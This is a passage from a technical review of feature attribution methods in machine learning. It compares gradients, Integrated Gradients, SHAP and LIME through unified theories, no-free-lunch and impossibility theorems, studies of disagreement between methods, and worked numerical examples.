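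Deng, Zou and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in two 2021 papers. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* covered seven methods and found that those which followed more principles performed better on real datasets. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* found the same across fourteen methods. However, both papers used a different list of principles, which included the unbiased selection of a baseline. The 2024 list omits that principle, so the earlier correlation does not test the three principles on the 2024 list.

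## The case that the right method depends on the question asked

Several attribution methods satisfy the axioms but still give different explanations. Some researchers expect this because they think the methods measure different properties of a network. If so, a unified theory can help match a method to a stated purpose but can't identify one method as best overall.

### Two correct rankings of the same features

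Let $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+0.1x_2$, with the input $(0.1, 10)$, so that the output is 1.2. The gradient gives scores of 2 and 0.1, which ranks $x_1$ first by a factor of twenty. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.2 and 1.0, which ranks $x_2$ first by a factor of five. Both calculations are exact, and because the function is linear, saturation and interaction effects cannot explain the disagreement.

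The gradient is the right method for finding which feature would change the output more if both rose by the same small amount, and Integrated Gradients is the right one for finding where the 1.2 came from, because it assigns $x_2$ the 1.0 it supplied. The gradient's ranking is also meaningful only if equal steps in the two features are comparable. If $x_2$ is a length of 10 millimetres, expressing it in metres raises its gradient from 0.1 to 100 and reverses the ranking, while the Integrated Gradients scores stay the same.

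### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, build a general theory around differences of this kind. They treat an attribution as the weights of a simple model $g$ that imitates the network on a set of altered inputs. If $x_\xi$ is the input $x$ after some random alteration $\xi$, the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

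Here $\mathcal G$ is the class of simple models (linear for all the methods below), the distribution of $\xi$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$. LIME was originally motivated this way. The new result is that methods with quite different origins fit the same template.

Some of the methods use squared error, which compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$. The others use gradient matching, which compares their slopes:

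$$\ell = \bigl\lVert \nabla_\xi f(x_\xi)-\nabla_\xi g(\xi)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

For a linear $g$, the second gradient is the list of scores, and the list with the smallest average squared distance from a set of vectors is their mean. If $\xi$ is noise added to the input, the scores are therefore the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad. If the alteration instead multiplies every feature by the same random number between 0 and 1, the chain rule contributes a factor of $x_i$, so the scores are $x_i$ times the average gradient between zero and the input, which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

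The table lists all eight methods. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to features instead of switching them off, and KernelSHAP is the weighted regression that returns Shapley values.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus normally distributed noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normally distributed noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
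| Integrated Gradients | Input times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | Input times a random number between $a$ and 1, as $a$ approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight near the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error in predicting the fall in output |

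Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation because these methods violate implementation invariance, and a best approximation to a function cannot depend on how a network implements it. They also exclude Grad-CAM, citing theoretical work that suggests its maps may not depend on the model. These exclusions conflict with the Taylor-based theory of Deng and colleagues, under which DeepLIFT is acceptable and occlusion is not. Unified theories can therefore disagree about which methods fail, because they start from different ideas of what an attribution is for.

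### The no-free-lunch theorem

An explanation fitted to one neighbourhood may fit badly elsewhere. To make this precise, Han and colleagues define

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{z}\ \ell(f,g,z),$$

the worst loss, over all possible inputs $z$, of the best single simple model. It is zero if $f$ is itself a simple model, and large if no simple model stays close to $f$ everywhere. Now take any explanation $g^*$ of the prediction at $x$, however small its loss on its own neighbourhood. The theorem guarantees another neighbourhood on which its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

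The proof constructs the bad neighbourhood using $z_{\text{adv}}$, the point where $g^*$ has its greatest loss over all possible inputs. The neighbourhood consists of altered inputs drawn uniformly from the straight line between $x$ and $z_{\text{adv}}$. Since the line includes $z_{\text{adv}}$, the largest loss on it is the largest loss $g^*$ has anywhere. That loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, because no simple model has a worst loss below this value.

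The saturated function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ illustrates the theorem for inputs from 0 to 2, with absolute difference as the loss. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the explanation is the constant 1, which matches $f$ perfectly between 1 and 2. Its largest error is 1, at $x=0$, where $f$ returns 0. The best straight line, $\tfrac14+\tfrac12x$, has a maximum error of 0.25, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=0.25$ and the gradient's error exceeds it, as the theorem requires. The neighbourhood constructed in the proof is the segment from 2 to 0, the same segment that Integrated Gradients uses with a zero baseline.

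The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a given explanation does badly on some neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood may extend to inputs that no user cares about, and the theorem doesn't show that another method does better there. One method could still beat the others on every neighbourhood of practical interest. If the network is nearly linear, $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It still shows that faithfulness, in the sense of approximating the network, can depend on the neighbourhood.

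### Model recovery

Han and colleagues nevertheless offer a rule for choosing among methods, which they call model recovery. If the network is itself a simple model, the explanation should be that model for some setting of the noise. For $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$, methods that add continuous noise (the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME) return the weights $w_i$ and pass. The other five methods return $w_ix_i$ and fail. In the example above, the methods that pass return 2 and 0.1, while the others return 0.2 and 1.0.

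Integrated Gradients and gradient times input would pass if they left out the multiplication by the input. A similar change helps LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, but not always. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, these three methods use only the outputs at 0 and 1, which are both zero, so they can't detect how the function varies between those points. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that add noise, or the altered versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When each feature is either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For discrete features with more than two values, they consider none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one from the template.

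The rule is hard to reconcile with the no-free-lunch theorem. The rule counts scores of 0.2 and 1.0 as a failure, even though they correctly show how much each feature contributed to the output of 1.2. Anyone who knows the input can also convert these scores into the coefficients by dividing each by $x_i$, unless $x_i$ is zero. Model recovery is therefore not a neutral test of faithfulness, because it favours people who want to know a function's coefficients over people who want to know how one output arose.

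Success on linear functions is also weak evidence that a method works on deep networks, because a linear test can't detect faults that appear only in nonlinear functions. The gradient passes such a test, but it assigns zero attribution to a saturated feature that has moved the output away from the baseline. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, so it returns the exact coefficients of an ordinary linear model, even though the theory doesn't cover it.

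The result does carry over in one limited sense. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, and the gradient recovers the linear function for the region containing $x$. How widely this explanation applies depends on the size of the region, which model recovery does not measure.

### A ranking that reverses with the test

Han and colleagues tested their theory on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 observations of countries between 2000 and 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 applications for credit secured on a home, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind. On each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, which had three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. They explained the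 models' predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

In their first experiment, they computed seven of the methods (all except C-LIME) twice, once with a standard software library and once by fitting $g$ directly. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. The gradient and SmoothGrad formed one cluster, and the other five methods formed a second. The second experiment checked model recovery on the linear and logistic regressions, and the results matched the algebra.

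In the third experiment, they altered the features that each method scored lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change was better, because it meant those features hardly mattered. When they replaced the features with zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The same reversal appeared on both datasets and for all the models. It also appeared when they altered the highest-scoring features, where a larger change was better.

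They present this as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, but the reversal also appeared in the linear regression, where $d(f,\mathcal G)=0$ and the theorem does not apply. The function $2x_1+0.1x_2$ shows why. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.2 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 1.0, so this test ranks $x_2$ higher, as Integrated Gradients does. Adding equal noise to each feature moves the output twenty times as much through $x_1$, so this test ranks $x_1$ higher, as the gradient does. Multiplying the gradient by the input is enough to reverse the ranking, even in a linear function.

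There was also little nonlinearity for the networks to learn. On the WHO data, the best of them reduced the test error (mean squared error) from $9.80\times10^{-5}$ to $8.11\times10^{-5}$, and on HELOC, accuracy rose only from 74% to 75%. The experiment is good evidence that the alterations used in a test can decide which method ranks first, but it is much weaker evidence about large image or language networks.

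### Three choices in removing a feature

People who agree to measure the effect of removing features still have to decide what removal means. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe each of 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to study, and how to summarise the effects.

A method can remove features by setting them to zero or another default, drawing replacements from the data, or training a separate model for each set of features. Some methods blur part of an image, but Covert and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully remove the feature, because blurring hardly hides something as large as a mountain.

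The behaviour we want to explain can be a model's prediction or its error. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of default to a borrower who in fact repaid. A feature that raised that figure gets a positive score if we are explaining the prediction, but a negative score if we are explaining accuracy. We can also study error over a whole dataset to explain the model in general rather than its result for one borrower.

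The summary can come from removing each feature alone, adding each alone, fitting a linear model or computing Shapley values. Changing occlusion along any one dimension gives a closely related method. Filling in plausible values instead of zeros gives Prediction Difference Analysis. Measuring the effect on the error instead of the prediction gives the quantity that CXPlain estimates. Summarizing each feature by the average output over random masks that include it gives RISE. Each change alters the question in a way that a user can understand, which is harder to see when the methods appear under separate names.

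Covert and colleagues also combined five removal rules with five summaries to explain a 14-layer network that classified handwritten digits. They ran deletion tests on 100 digits and recorded the network's error, so that a higher number is better. One version of the test set deleted pixels to zero. Another used a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the network's predictions when pixels are missing. Deletion tests have other faults, but this comparison isolates the effect of the removal rule:

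| Shapley values computed by | Test deletes with zeros | Test deletes with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pixels to zero | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Using the surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 |

Each explanation performed best when the test removed pixels in the same way that the explanation did. However, Shapley values were the best of the five summaries in both versions. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the test, which removes sets of every size, as the Shapley value does. These results suggest that the Shapley value is a good default for someone who has fixed the removal rule and wants to account for sets of all sizes.

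Among rules for removing features, Covert and colleagues favour replacing the absent features with values drawn from the data, conditional on the features that are present, because they consider it the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability. But this rule can credit a feature the network never uses, so it would mislead an auditor who asks whether the network uses a particular feature.

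### Why methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often methods disagree and asked people what they did about it. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. They used interviews with data scientists to build six measures of whether two explanations agree on which features are in the top few, their order, their signs, or the relative order of particular features of interest.

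One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had 4,937 defendants and seven features. With so few features, KernelSHAP could use all 128 possible sets of features, so sampling error can't explain its disagreements with other methods. Across all measures and models, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. For the network, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. The German Credit data, with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, showed broadly the same pattern with more disagreement.

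The theory of local approximation explains this split, and one can derive it for logistic regression, where each partial derivative is the feature's weight times a factor shared by all features. Averaging over noise changes only that factor, so the gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features identically. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranks them the same way as gradient times input, because both methods score each feature as $w_ix_i$ times a factor shared by all features.

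The other datasets fit the theory less well. On news articles, the gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, although the theory puts them in different groups. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which used whole image segments as features, had a rank correlation of 0.90. At the pixel level, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

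The theory is compatible with these results, because SmoothGrad approaches the gradient only as the noise shrinks, and in a large network the gradient may change a great deal within a small distance. However, the theory doesn't predict how much any two methods will disagree on a given network. It convincingly explains why methods disagree in simple models, but in complicated ones it shows little more than that disagreement is unsurprising.

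Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), agreement with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%). One participant said the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare with a baseline individual or to understand immediate local behaviour, which is the view Han and colleagues defend.

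Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but it suggests that practitioners rarely begin by asking what each method measures. Measuring fidelity may only shift the problem to choosing a metric. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* argues that the number of available metrics leaves users unclear about how to proceed.

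*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets engineers control how much the methods disagree when they train a model. That could spare users some confusion. But if the methods measure different things, as they do for $2x_1+0.1x_2$, their disagreement is correct, and training the model to make them agree doesn't make either one a better answer to the user's question.

### Stating the choices openly

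Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms restrict methods too much. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. For a smooth function and any chosen point $x_0$, its scores are

$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x_0)}{\partial x_i}+r_i .$$

This holds because $f$ is the sum of its linear approximation at $x_0$ and a remainder, and linearity lets the method score the two parts separately. The completeness and dummy axioms determine the scores of the linear part, and $r_i$ is the score of the remainder. If $f$ is nearly linear, $r_i$ is small, so all such methods give scores close to gradient times input.

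Their bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of $f$ and the number of features, so it may be very loose for an image network. It also assumes that a small change in a function's values causes only a small change in the scores, which is not true of Integrated Gradients. For example, adding $0.01\sin\bigl(10{,}000(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01, but with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, it changes the two scores by 100 and −100.

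Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping linearity and this continuity assumption, and dropping the other axioms. A standard theorem then implies that every score is a weighted sum of the function's outputs,

$$a_i=\int f(z)\,d\mu_{i,x}(z),$$

where $\mu_{i,x}$ records how much each possible input $z$ counts towards feature $i$. Choosing a method means choosing these weights. For ReLU networks the integral becomes a sum over the regions in which the network is linear.

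This formulation makes the choice explicit, but it permits some that few users would accept. In the simplest weighting that Taimeskhanov and Garreau discuss, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ at $(1,1)$, $x_2$ scores 0.5 even though the function does not use it. They also show how to choose weights that optimise a measure of success, but only when the correct features are already known.

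Sarpong and Commey stay closer to existing methods and identify five choices that determine a set of attribution scores. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples of methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP methods |
| Baseline | What to compare the input with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
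| Path | Which route to take from baseline to input | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity to pass back through the layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. They recommend checking the value functions and baselines next, and then each method's approximation error. Researchers should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

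They also propose a ten-item checklist for published studies. Authors would state:

- the model and the output they explain;
- what counts as a feature, and how they processed the scores for display;
- the baseline;
- the value function or perturbation distribution;
- the path or sampling scheme;
- which axioms hold;
- the approximation error and random seeds;
- the result of a randomization test;
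- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- the failures known to affect methods of that kind.

For SHAP scores on a credit model, for example, the last item might warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

The checklist would let readers tell whether two studies measured the same thing, but it gives no guidance on what the studies should have measured. Sarpong and Commey attribute each failure to using a method for a question that "it was not designed to answer", and someone could excuse any bad result that way. Users can rule out this excuse by stating the question before they see the scores. For example, someone who asks for the effect of setting each feature to zero, one at a time, can compute it directly and mark any other number wrong.

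### Users who cannot name a neighbourhood

Most people who want an explanation do not have a neighbourhood in mind. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may only ask why. If the applicant wants to know which small changes would help, the gradient or SmoothGrad is a reasonable choice, provided that the features are on comparable scales. If the applicant wants to know how the application differed from a typical successful one, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values would suit better, with that typical applicant as the baseline. Asking what the person wants to know can therefore narrow the choice considerably, even if they have never heard of a baseline.

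It works less well for images. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to a recommendation has no particular noise level in mind, and a black image is not a scan of a healthy patient. Han and colleagues leave the user to decide which neighbourhood best suits the context. But a user who could specify the neighbourhood, the loss and the class of simple models could fit the explanation directly, without choosing a named method.

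Even when the neighbourhood is specified, the explanation may not be useful, because the best linear fit may still be poor. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, SmoothGrad's expected scores are both zero at every noise level, although the output changes whenever both features move. Users therefore need to know the fit's error as well as the scores, and Han and colleagues sensibly recommend tuning the fit on held-out altered inputs. Users who still can't choose a neighbourhood can compute scores for several plausible ones. If the same features rank first each time, the choice matters little for that prediction. Otherwise, any single ranking should be reported with its neighbourhood.

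## The case that attributions cannot support general claims about a network

People usually read attribution scores to predict what the network would do with another input. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped, and a hospital wants to know whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. In an analysis of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result for overall survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot guarantee inferences of this kind unless the user knows more about the network.

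### Attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis. The user picks an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a distance $\delta$, and asks how the output behaves when $x_j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of networks that behave in one way, such as those whose output rises with the feature, and let $\mathcal F_1$ be the set that behave in a contrasting way. The user sees the scores $a(f)$ and applies a rule $h$ that turns them into a probability of rejecting the hypothesis that $f$ is in $\mathcal F_0$. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

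$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(a(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(a(f)).$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value over the set, so specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when $f$ is in $\mathcal F_1$. A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1-\tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$. These add up to 1, so a rule is better than guessing only if its sum is above 1.

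It is reasonable to judge a rule by the network on which it does worst, because every rule would pass if it only had to be right about some network. Statisticians apply the same standard when they require a test to keep its error rate below 5% for every state of the world in which the hypothesis is true.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of $x$, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside it. A black baseline image usually meets this condition, because black is far from the value of most pixels that anyone wants to explain. Second, the class of possible networks contains functions that have the behaviour in question near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

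Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every rule $h$ satisfy

$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h).$$

Scores can satisfy both completeness and linearity, and these scores still account correctly for the difference between the output and the baseline. But the theorem implies that the user can't safely infer the network's behaviour near $x$ from them.

The proof builds networks that are sums of functions of one feature each. For such a sum, linearity makes the score of feature $j$ depend only on its own function $f_j$, and completeness then fixes the score:

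$$a_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where $X_j$ is drawn from the baseline. The average includes values of $f_j$ outside the neighbourhood. By tilting the function there, one can give the average any value, and so obtain any score, without touching the function near $x$.

Here is a small case with one feature, an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.9 to 1.1:

$$f_{\text{up}}(z)=\begin{cases}1-z/9 & z<0.9\\ z & z\ge 0.9\end{cases}\qquad f_{\text{down}}(z)=\begin{cases}1+z/9 & z<0.9\\ 2-z & z\ge 0.9\end{cases}$$

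Both functions return 1 at the input and at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 0 in both. But near the input, one function rises and the other falls. A user who saw the 0 couldn't tell which way to move the feature, and would be wrong to conclude that moving it has no effect.

A handful of numbers cannot describe a whole function, so it is no surprise that two functions can share a score. The result goes further, because for any behaviour the user wants to test, two networks can differ in that behaviour and still share a score. It is also more damaging than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, because that theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a remote one, while this result places the failure in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

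### A score with the wrong sign

The trouble does not need an elaborate function. Let $f(x)=x^2-x$ with the input $x=1$, and let the baseline be $\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$ with equal probability. The slope at the input is $2x-1=+1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, so the average output over the baseline is 0.75. Since $f(1)=0$, completeness requires a score of

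$$0-0.75=-0.75.$$

A user who took the negative score to mean that $x$ should be lower would move in the wrong direction. The baseline at $\sqrt{0.75}$, where the output is about −0.12, would alone give a small positive score. The score is negative because the output at the more distant baseline, $-\sqrt{0.75}$, is about 1.62, which outweighs the other value. The −0.75 is a correct comparison with the baseline, but it gives no reliable information about the slope.

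This function belongs to the family $ax^n-x$, which Bilodeau and colleagues use to study average performance rather than the worst case. They draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and prove that, for suitable baselines, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. With $n=2$ and the baseline above, the signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws.

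### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then looked for the same failure in networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs in CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for twenty test examples. They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

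To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature took evenly spaced values up to 10% of its range on either side of its original value. Recourse means a change that a person could make to get a better decision, and the recourse task was to say whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The spurious-feature task was to say whether the output varied unusually widely as the feature moved, compared with the variation for 100 other examples. The recourse rule compared the score with a threshold, and the spurious-feature rule compared the score's absolute value with a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule.

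SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, but it was often close to guessing with either. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to nearby outputs.

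The tabular results are more convincing. They test whether a method can show which way to move a feature, which is a practical question, and some methods did this well, so the task was possible. The successful methods are the ones that examine a small region around the input, which fits the view that methods measure different things. The image results are harder to interpret. Each test altered one pixel, which may hardly affect the output, whereas people read a saliency map by regions. When the changes were below 1% of the range, the output sometimes did not change at all within the computer's precision. Even the gradient failed on images, which is odd because it ought to predict the effect of a small change to one pixel. Very small differences in output may have made some of the "correct" answers unreliable.

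### Whether the worst case matters

A natural objection to the theorem is that nobody trains a network to deceive its users, so training might never produce functions like $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{down}}$. The richness assumption concerns what a class of networks can represent rather than what training finds. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this point and say that their theory does not rule out help from structure in the data or the learning algorithm.

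The reply is logically correct, but it does little to support the use of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If training made their scores reliable guides to local behaviour, it should have done so at least in the small tabular networks, but there too the scores were mostly close to guessing. The reply is stronger for the gradient, whose partial success shows that training can produce networks simple enough for a local method to describe. None of this establishes how any method performs on much larger networks. Anyone relying on the reply therefore needs evidence about the particular network, and the obvious way to get it is to alter some inputs and see how the output changes.

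*InstaSHAP* (2025) defends SHAP more specifically, arguing that the theorem concerns a score at a single point. The same questions become easy if the user has the whole curve of a feature's scores as its value changes. For $x^2-x$ with the baseline above, the score rises from −0.75 at $x=1$ to −0.64 at $x=1.1$, which correctly indicates a positive slope. This is a good answer for networks in which features do not interact, although computing the curve means evaluating the network at many points, which a user could do without SHAP.

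*InstaSHAP* describes interactions between features as the true limitation of SHAP. Interactions can also make the curve of a feature's score against its value misleading. For $f=x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0,-2)$ and $x_2=1$, the Shapley score of $x_1$ is $-x_1/2$, which falls as $x_1$ increases even though the output rises.

Others have responded by changing what a method computes. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason to build an attribution method that does not have to satisfy completeness or linearity. But the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete and still failed on the images, so escaping the theorem's assumptions does not guarantee success. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features together. It proves that scores for separate features cannot model some very simple functions with a single correlation, and that grouped scores can.

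### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then answering it by running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output stays at zero as one feature increases by up to $\delta$, or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. Suppose also that the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. The user tries $n$ random values and concludes that the network is sensitive if any output exceeds zero. The test never raises a false alarm, and according to their theorem its chance of detecting a real effect is

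$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

The fraction is the share of the range that must give a positive output if the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at all. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$ it is 0.4, so five random queries detect the effect 92% of the time. For $p$ features that may move together, the fraction becomes $0.4^p$. Ten features then need about 22,000 queries for a 90% chance of detection, and twenty need about 210 million. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the peak is not at the edge of the range. If the output is positive only near a corner, the fraction halves for each feature, so ten features need about a thousand times as many queries.

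Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Another difficulty is that users rarely know the rate $L$ for a deep network.

For one feature at a time, though, querying the model directly can take fewer evaluations than attribution. The recourse experiments needed 20 evaluations per feature to find the correct answer, or about 200 for a table with ten features. The SHAP scores under test averaged over 100 baseline examples and 500 sets of features, which could mean 50,000 evaluations. Someone with a specific question about one feature has little reason to compute SHAP first. Attribution may still help a user decide where to start when there are too many features to try, but the user should then check the high-scoring features by altering them.

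### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for much less from an explanation. They do not require it to settle a particular question, only to tell the user something about other inputs that the prediction did not already tell. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that the user considers possible, and let $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ be the explanation of $f$ at the input $x_0$. Before and after the explanation, the functions still in play are

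$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$
$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs on the sample that was possible before. Ruling out functions is not enough if others with the same outputs on the sample remain.

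The output and gradient of a linear function at one point determine the whole function. If functions can also have tiny wiggles that keep them within a small distance of a linear one, the gradient becomes uninformative. A wiggle that fits between $x_0$ and the nearest sampled input can give the gradient at $x_0$ any value without changing the outputs on the sample.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP and for anchors and counterfactuals, two kinds of explanation that do not score features. An anchor is a rule describing a box around the input in which most inputs get the same label, and a counterfactual is another input that gets a different label. Several of the results concern decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can apply to one input.

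| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
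| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses outputs far from $x_0$. But apart from the average output, it uses only inputs that share the exact value of at least one feature with $x_0$, and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution almost never do. A deep enough tree can therefore have any outputs on the sample and keep the same SHAP scores. This holds even for a sum of deep trees that each use one feature, the additive case in which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. It also holds after any finite number of explanations, which limits the defence in *InstaSHAP*, because a finite set of scores fixes the curve of a feature's contribution only if the user knows that the curve does not jump between the explained inputs.

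Bilodeau and colleagues are more favourable to the gradient, stating that it always detects whether a function is sensitive to a small enough change. However, how small the change must be depends on the function. The gradient of $Kz^2$ at $z=0$ is 0 for every $K$, but at a distance $\delta$ the output is $K\delta^2$, which can be made as large as one likes by increasing $K$. No single distance works for all differentiable functions, so the guarantee needs the limit on the gradient's rate of change that Günther and colleagues impose.

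With such a limit, the gradient becomes useful in a way that a user can calculate. If the gradient of a one-feature function is $+1$ at the input and cannot change faster than 2 per unit, then

$$f(x_0+t)\ge f(x_0)+t-t^2 \quad\text{for } t\ge 0,$$

so any increase smaller than 1 is certain to raise the output. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users information about the function's complexity along with the explanation. For a deep network, a limit that developers can prove may be too loose to support a conclusion like this one.

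In these negative results, "uninformative" means only that the user can't rule out any outputs with certainty. Someone with good reason to think that a network usually varies smoothly could still learn from a gradient, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. The bar for "informative" is low. The proof for SHAP on trees of depth 10 relies on samples large enough to use up all 1,024 leaves, and ruling out one pattern of outputs on so many inputs might be of no practical help. Any actual network has a fixed size and so belongs to a restricted class of functions, but that restriction alone may be too weak to matter.

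The theory covers only tabular data, and its authors reject the conclusion that these explanations are useless. They think explanations can help people explore data or debug code, where an occasional wrong inference may do little harm, and that the danger is in using them for high-risk decisions.

### Recourse against robustness

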